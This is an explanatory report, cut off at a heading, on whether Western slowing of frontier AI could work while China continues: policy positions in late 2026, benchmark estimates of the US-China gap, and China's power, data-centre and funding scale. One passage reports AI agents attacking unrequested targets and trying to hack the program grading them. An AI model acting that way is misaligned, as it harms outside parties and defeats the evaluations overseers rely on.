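# Can Western restraint on advanced AI work if China keeps going?

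## What is the argument that Western restraint would only hand the lead to China?

Restraint on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means any deliberate limit on how fast or how far companies and governments develop or deploy it, from safety testing before a release to a complete halt. People who favour restraint worry that humans could lose control of the systems, or that criminals and hostile governments could use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the United States, home to the companies with the strongest models, critics regularly reply that American limits would bind American companies while Chinese developers carried on. China would then have the most powerful systems, and the dangers would be just as great.

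Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said on 13 September 2026 that he opposed a moratorium on AI because "China will overlap us", as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). In the same interview, Johnson said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). President Trump told reporters that day that "whoever wins AI, wins". A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

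Johnson was objecting both to a moratorium, which stops work altogether, and to an emergency law, which might require little more than tests and reports. The United States would lose its lead because of a law like that only if the race were extremely close.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A country's lead is how much earlier its best models reach a given capability than another country's do.

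Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, considers compute the most important ingredient of a frontier model and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. The company credits this lead partly to export controls, which are government rules that ban companies from sending chips, chip-making tools or computing services to certain countries, or require a licence to do so.

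The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It gives a trailing company some of the abilities the leader paid to create.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Companies have for years used models to write code and to make their chips work more efficiently. In the most extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without human involvement. If each generation speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing, which is one reason people in this debate care so much about who reaches that point first.

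### From safety rules to a treaty

Safety rules require developers to test their models, report incidents, admit outside inspectors or hold back a product that fails. These rules don't directly limit the speed of development, but complying with them takes time. Governments can also act against a single product. Parekh recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

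Pacing means improving capabilities more slowly without stopping development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, popularized the word. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. One way to pace is to require a waiting period before a company may use a new and much stronger model to improve later models.

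A pause stops the development of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. It need not affect models already in use. A country can pause unilaterally, whatever its rivals do, or it can practise conditional restraint, which means stopping, slowing or testing only as long as the other side does the same.

A treaty would set the same limits for all its members, and it needs verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for a treaty that would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The proposed treaty is an end goal, to be reached in stages.

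Whether Western restraint would work depends on what it is meant to achieve. Someone worried about catastrophe will ask whether it lowers the risk worldwide, whoever builds the systems. A defence official is more likely to ask whether the United States would still lead after the delay, and a diplomat whether China would respond with some restraint of its own. A measure can achieve one of these goals but not another. A three-month pause with no safety work would keep the lead without lowering the risk. A long pause might use up the whole lead and still make the world safer if Beijing took it as a reason to negotiate.

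### The five premises

Politicians tend to put the argument in a sentence. To get from "China will not stop" to "so the West should not slow down", however, it needs something like five premises:

1. China would continue whatever the West did.
2. China could catch up in the time that the West gave away.
3. Restraint would cost the West more than it bought.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing.
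5. The two sides cannot reach an agreement that both would keep.

Chinese companies would almost certainly go on building AI. But the argument holds only if they would also push towards the same dangerous capabilities whether or not American companies go first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes that they would. Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. It focuses on spreading AI applications through industry. Official silence is weak evidence about what Chinese companies would do, though, and Transformer also notes that the heads of several of them have said they want to build AGI.

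How soon China would catch up depends on how far behind it is and how quickly it would close the gap once American companies slowed, two questions that people often conflate. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the second matters most for pacing. Some of China's capability is homegrown, but some comes from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage, and there would be less to take if the American frontier moved more slowly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy for it, claims for the same reason that American pacing would slow China too. *America First*, a 2026 post, starts from the stronger claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could pace AI by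 itself.

The value of restraint depends on how dangerous the technology is and on what developers would do with the extra time. Trump calls the dire warnings exaggerated, and if he is right, even a short delay is not worthwhile. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He estimates that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects the work to need many years. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the American lead is nowhere near that long, so getting the risk very low probably takes an agreement with China. The longer the safety work takes, the more the China objection matters, because a lead might cover one year of caution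 but not ten.

The least argued part of the case for racing is the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing, perhaps because its proponents find it obvious. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count, and why, if AI became powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, we should assume the United States would still control it. This last question seems to me the hardest for the racing side, because it matters much less which country built the system if nobody can control it.

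People who say no agreement is possible may worry that China would refuse to sign, or that it would sign and then cheat. Better verification would help with cheating but would do little about a refusal.

All five premises apply to a unilateral pause, but not to every form of restraint. Most do not apply to conditional restraint, because the side that holds back can start again if the other does not follow. The main question there is whether it would notice in time that the other side had not followed. A treaty depends mainly on whether the parties can agree and verify compliance. Modest safety rules are vulnerable mainly to the claim about catching up, and only if the lead is so short that a few weeks matter.

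Opponents of restraint often argue against a unilateral pause when someone has proposed something else. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes this in a dialogue where one speaker keeps describing a negotiated, mutually enforceable halt and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused alone. The satire is fair to much of the public debate, but less fair to people who have considered an agreement and think China would break it.

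### How the argument spread

According to Transformer, the American fear of losing an AI race began in 2017. That year China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles noticed at once. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

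The argument soon entered disputes over regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Advocates of military AI used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called in 2021 for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and for tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

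In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, the belief took hold among officials that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this winner-takes-all belief and traces the current export controls partly to it. Two widely read essays from 2024 took the idea further. Amodei proposed that a group of democracies should scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

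Under Trump, the fear of China remained, but chip export policy reversed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad rather than withhold them. Companies also cited the race with China to oppose state laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025, the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China.

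The same premise has been used to justify strict chip controls and chip sales, more military spending and fewer safety rules. That is a reason to be wary of it as a slogan, but it does not make it false. The publication Transformer also has ties to the dispute. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, shaped some of the policy in question and has close links with Anthropic.

### Who has wanted what since September 2026

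Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates the current debate from that announcement. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over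 the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately, whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology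 commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The complaint has some force, because chip controls may provide the lead time that slowing down would use up, but they also make it harder to coordinate with China.

Parekh writes that by that Saturday night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier.

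The administration and its allies in Congress put staying ahead first, though they do not reject every safeguard. Johnson wanted companies to take the lead on safer AI. After a White House meeting between Trump, the cabinet and industry leaders on 29 September, he predicted that it would be remembered as one of the most historic gatherings ever held (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). A White House accord on superintelligence has since called for embedded evaluators across the industry, according to Amodei. Bessent said in June that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). By November he was also promising in a speech that the two countries would exchange testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay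 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

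Amodei wants both talks with China and export controls. His answer to the objection that restraint would hand China the lead, as summarized in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The essay backs three chip bills for this purpose. Amodei opposes a halt, but he has since said that a temporary one could be worth considering if other major countries joined. He doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, which reported both remarks.

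The AI Futures Project answered the next day that this does not go far enough. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

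PauseAI, an activist group, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that no country would fall behind by doing so. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, would start with a conditional pause among company leaders, followed by one between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten quotes all three as evidence that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". That is nearly right, but the AI Futures Project's pause would start unilaterally, before China had agreed to anything. Its defenders accept this because they expect moving first to improve the chances of a deal.

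The balance in Washington may also shift. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

### What the speakers stand to gain

Many of these people have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls would keep out of China. Developers that cite China to argue against regulation would avoid the cost of complying with it.

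The companies that ask for a slowdown have interests too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to everyone tends to favor the leader. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so limits on Chinese compute would hamper its rivals. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested another motive, the "massive product-liability exposure" that companies would face if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

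Investors could encourage restraint or discourage it. AI stocks fell in the week of the first essay, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counted the planned share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI as a strong incentive not to slow down. But after Anthropic went public, its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

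Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. Martin says they hesitate because each company fears the other would take advantage of a unilateral slowdown. The argument about China rests on the same fear, but these two companies are in the same country, so a single government could bind them both.

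## How far behind the United States is China?

Most independent tests in 2026 placed the best public Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. But Stanford University's annual survey of AI called the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, and in July several commentators thought a new Chinese model had erased it. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

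### Turning scores into months

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the level of the follower's best model today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published estimates are usually backward-looking, because forward-looking ones require forecasts of chips, talent and how much AI will speed up research.

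To compare models on a common scale, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from student testing, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

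The Beijing company Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 157.3 points. The American record was 156.2 after GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February, and it rose to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Kimi K3's score falls between those two, and its announcement came 5.3 months after the first model and 4.4 months after the second. Interpolating linearly between the two scores puts it 4.9 months behind the American frontier.

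The lag can also be estimated from the rate of progress. Since September 2024 the frontier has gained about 14 points a year. Kimi K3 was 5.15 points below Claude Fable 5, the best American model on the list that day, which is about 4.4 months of progress at that rate. Fable 5 had already been out for five weeks, so the full lag by this method is about 5.6 months.

These answers are less exact than they look. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so even if the American scores were exactly right, the lag could be anywhere from under three months to about seven months.

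The evaluation company Arena measures user preference by showing people answers from two anonymous models, asking which they prefer, and turning the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 had a rating of 1,679 for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), against 1,631 for Fable 5. On the usual chess scale, a 48-point lead means that voters would choose Kimi K3 about 57% of the time. The 2.9% difference between the ratings means very little, because the ratings start from an arbitrary number. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without bringing the models any closer.

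### The estimates up to mid-2026

Epoch AI has compared the best Chinese model with earlier American frontier models for every day since 2023. It found that, up to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14. The gap was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. Every model at the frontier in those years was American.

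Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are not, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair substitute for the gap between the countries. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives an average gap of four months for January to May 2026. Epoch counted an open model as behind only when the leading model was significantly better, which lowers the figure.

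Stanford's 2026 AI Index compared models using a leaderboard based on users' votes. According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. If the ratings were around 1,500, that is a lead of about 40 points, and voters would pick the American model about 56% of the time, so ordinary users would barely notice the difference. But in mid-March the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, Kimi K2.5, was ten points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The Stanford comparison is good evidence that Chinese models please users about as well as American ones, but weak evidence about the most difficult work, which few voters ask for or could judge.

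The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading US models, with roughly the ability of GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). CAISI chose nine benchmarks before seeing any results and gave equal weight to the five fields they covered: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

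Epoch's separate scores, 149.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5, support the American agency's finding, which readers might otherwise suspect of being what its government wanted to hear. A larger problem is that DeepSeek V4 may not have been China's best model, so eight months may overstate the gap between the countries. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch gives it 151.0, which would make the gap about five to six and a half months.

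CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months before it.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 changed the debate over how far behind China is. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

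Results were different on harder tests. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 got about 39% right on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic got close to 90%.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot published its weights. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they asked it to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi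 K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. The institutes call these results preliminary.

Estimates of the overall gap fall between those in the headlines and those based on the hacking results. scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, using a preliminary score that Epoch has since raised. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

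### Why the estimates disagree

Public benchmarks can make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. The questions circulate online, so they may end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models for that type of task. Held-out tests, which the testers keep private, avoid much of this problem. On a well-known public test of software repairs, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's held-out test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks also made V4 look only about two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight.

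This pattern does not prove that the Chinese companies trained on the answers. PortBench may just be harder, and differences between strong models often don't show up on easy tests. On CAISI's three mathematics competitions, for example, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. American companies also have a strong incentive to practise for public tests.

The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 measured vision or agentic tasks (work that a model carries out over many steps), and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a popular index that also gives more than half its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and on it Kimi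 K3 was only about a month and a half behind. scaling01 calls this index a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right, and a business choosing a model might reasonably prefer it to Epoch's.

Low prices also make Chinese models look closer to American ones. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A low price helps a company win customers, but it is little evidence of which country will first build a model that can do something new and dangerous. List prices can also mislead, because the cost of a task depends on how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the model uses. Kimi K3's published results all come from its highest effort setting, and Mowshowitz notes that it typically used far more tokens than its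 American rivals did in similar tests.

### What public scores leave out

Almost all these estimates count from the day a company releases a model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. scaling01 puts that model at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, and the first released model on Epoch's list to reach that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. For about two months, the real American frontier may have been well ahead of the public one. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which might add another month to the true gap.

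Including Mythos Preview doesn't change a backward-looking estimate for Kimi K3, which scored well below that model, but it does change the forward-looking estimate. On scaling01's trend line for China as a whole, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. On the separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, this would happen in late December 2026, nearly nine months after the launch. These forecasts use the lower, preliminary score for Kimi K3, so they may slightly overstate how long China will take. Even so, China could take considerably longer to catch up than the usual figure of five or six months.

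Benchmarks also test one copy of a model at a time. A country with more and better chips can run more copies, and run them faster, which would matter greatly for finding software flaws or doing research. Two countries with equally good models could therefore have very unequal amounts of AI labour. The United States has the advantage because of its chip supply. scaling01 regards this as one reason the published gaps are too small.

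AI may also widen the gap by speeding up AI research. If a model of a given ability speeds up research equally in both countries, China would still reach each milestone the same number of months after the United States, but each month would bring more progress. A five-month lag is about six points when scores rise 14 points a year, and about twelve if that pace doubles. The lag in months would grow if China had fewer chips for running AI researchers and their experiments, and shrink if Chinese companies could copy the results, for instance through distillation. The early evidence is mixed. Anthropic's scores have been rising faster than any other company's, but Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level chip code that makes experiments run faster.

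### Is the gap shrinking?

The same calculation for earlier Chinese models that set a national record on Epoch AI's list gives a rough history of the gap. The two ends of each range are the time since the American record just below the Chinese score and the time since the one just above it.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Points behind the best US model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
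| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 3.0 | about 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 7.7 | 4.6–6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |

Most of these scores could be off by about two points, so small changes from row to row mean nothing. Each lag is also the shortest of its period, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese record.

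Measured in months, the gap shrank sharply between 2024 and early 2025, widened again during 2025, and narrowed slowly in the first half of 2026. Measured in points, it was larger in July 2026 than in May 2024. China was 14 months behind in May 2024 but only three points short, because the frontier was then moving slowly. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen almost twice as fast, and by July 2026 a gap of five months amounted to five points. Mowshowitz likewise says that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one.

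The lag has shortened in cybersecurity. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was slightly longer on extended attacks than on narrow tasks.

The main autumn figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It estimated that Chinese models performed 9% worse than American ones in May and 6% worse in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the shortfall fell to about 3%, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. China Daily is a state newspaper, but it also quoted Yu Xiaohui,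 the former head of a government research academy, on China's weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

A fall from 9% to 3% in a few months probably reflects real progress, though a percentage gap can also shrink because the leading models have little room left to improve on the test. More recently, on 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could instead reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. Ahmed's figure is a forecast, and the Bloomberg figure cannot be converted into months, so neither gives a strong reason to move far from the roughly five months that Kimi K3 suggested in July.

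## What can China's size supply, and what can it not?

China has 1.4 billion people and the world's largest manufacturing industry, and it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. People who expect China to win in AI often argue that its scale will overcome an American lead of about five months. Their opponents reply that a frontier model needs many inputs at once, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, especially advanced chips.

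### Electricity and data centres

China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to official data cited by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Its generation rose that year by almost 500 billion kilowatt-hours, about as much as Germany generates in a year (Ritchie, 2026, *China added a Germany-sized electricity grid last year*). American power plants will generate about 4.39 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2026, according to a US Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast that EconoTimes reported in December. American demand is growing by 2% a year (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*), so the yearly increase is less than a fifth of China's.

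The difference in new power plants looks even larger. China added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, while the United States added 53 GW, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But these figures include a lot of solar and wind capacity, which is often idle. Chinese plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year earlier, according to official data in Yicai (2026). The same caution applies to the American figures, since solar panels and batteries make up 79% of the capacity planned for 2026.

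Even so, China has spare power that parts of the United States lack. China's reserve margin, the capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%, according to The Next Web (2026). PJM, which runs the largest American grid, fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement in its auction for 2028–29. A shortage of electricity may already be slowing American companies, but it isn't the reason Chinese companies are behind the frontier.

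China also builds data centres quickly. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 GW of data centre capacity in China and 56 GW in the United States. They report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year, with few of the power constraints, labour shortages and protests that delay American projects. Published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of up to 15. Goldman Sachs put Chinese capacity at 60% of the American level in mid-2025, while these newer figures imply 43%.

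A data centre is of little use for AI without the right chips. China has about 22% of the world's data-centre capacity, by Everlyn and colleagues' count, but only about 11% of its AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures compute by the power the chips draw. Many of the data centres begun since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, as Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, and more than 100 projects came to nothing. The chip shortage is one reason, but local governments also rushed into the data-centre business, and much of China's older capacity suits small customers better than AI companies.

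### Money

In the most widely quoted comparison, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, more than three times the Chinese total. The data cover funding rounds, such as venture capital and private equity deals, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million.

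Private investment totals leave out much of China's money. Government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries that Beijing favours, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly over those years, this would be about $8 billion a year, and adding it to China's private total would cut the ratio to 14 to 1. The spending was probably more recent, since Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* dates the funds' investments to roughly the past decade. If all of it fell within ten years, the ratio would be about 9 to 1.

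In 2025 Beijing added two more funds, one worth 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for young AI companies and another worth 100 billion yuan for strategic industries. Wang explains that the national funds usually pass their money to provinces, cities and private fund managers, who are supposed to add their own. The larger fund is meant to attract a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over its lifetime.

The AI Index figure's biggest omission is what large companies spend from their own budgets. Alibaba, for example, can build a data centre without a funding round. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that 13 Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. But the AI Index also leaves out the budgets of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Rhodium Group estimates American data-centre investment at around $800 billion.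 On this fairer comparison, the United States outspends China by about 6 to 1.

Goldman Sachs gives two reasons why even that ratio may be misleading. Chinese data centres cost much less to build, and the government plans to put 2 trillion yuan, or about $60 billion a year, into computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Even if none of that overlapped with the companies' budgets, American spending would still be four times China's.

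Rhodium Group regards money as a second limit on Chinese AI, after chips. Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it was short of chips, not cash. But in the first half of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than their businesses brought in. American companies have the same shortfall and have borrowed heavily on the bond market to cover it, which Chinese companies have not yet done. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) puts revenue from Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together report. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, *China's AI financing gap*, 2026).

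Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks finance will probably matter more than chips in the long run. Wang argues that Chinese companies are held back mainly by a lack of customers, not funding. Both are probably right, but about different companies. A start-up in a fashionable field such as robotics can raise money easily, whereas training a frontier model takes more than most venture funds could provide. Rhodium Group expects state investment to keep going mainly to chips instead of frontier developers, though Beijing could change its mind.

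### People and data

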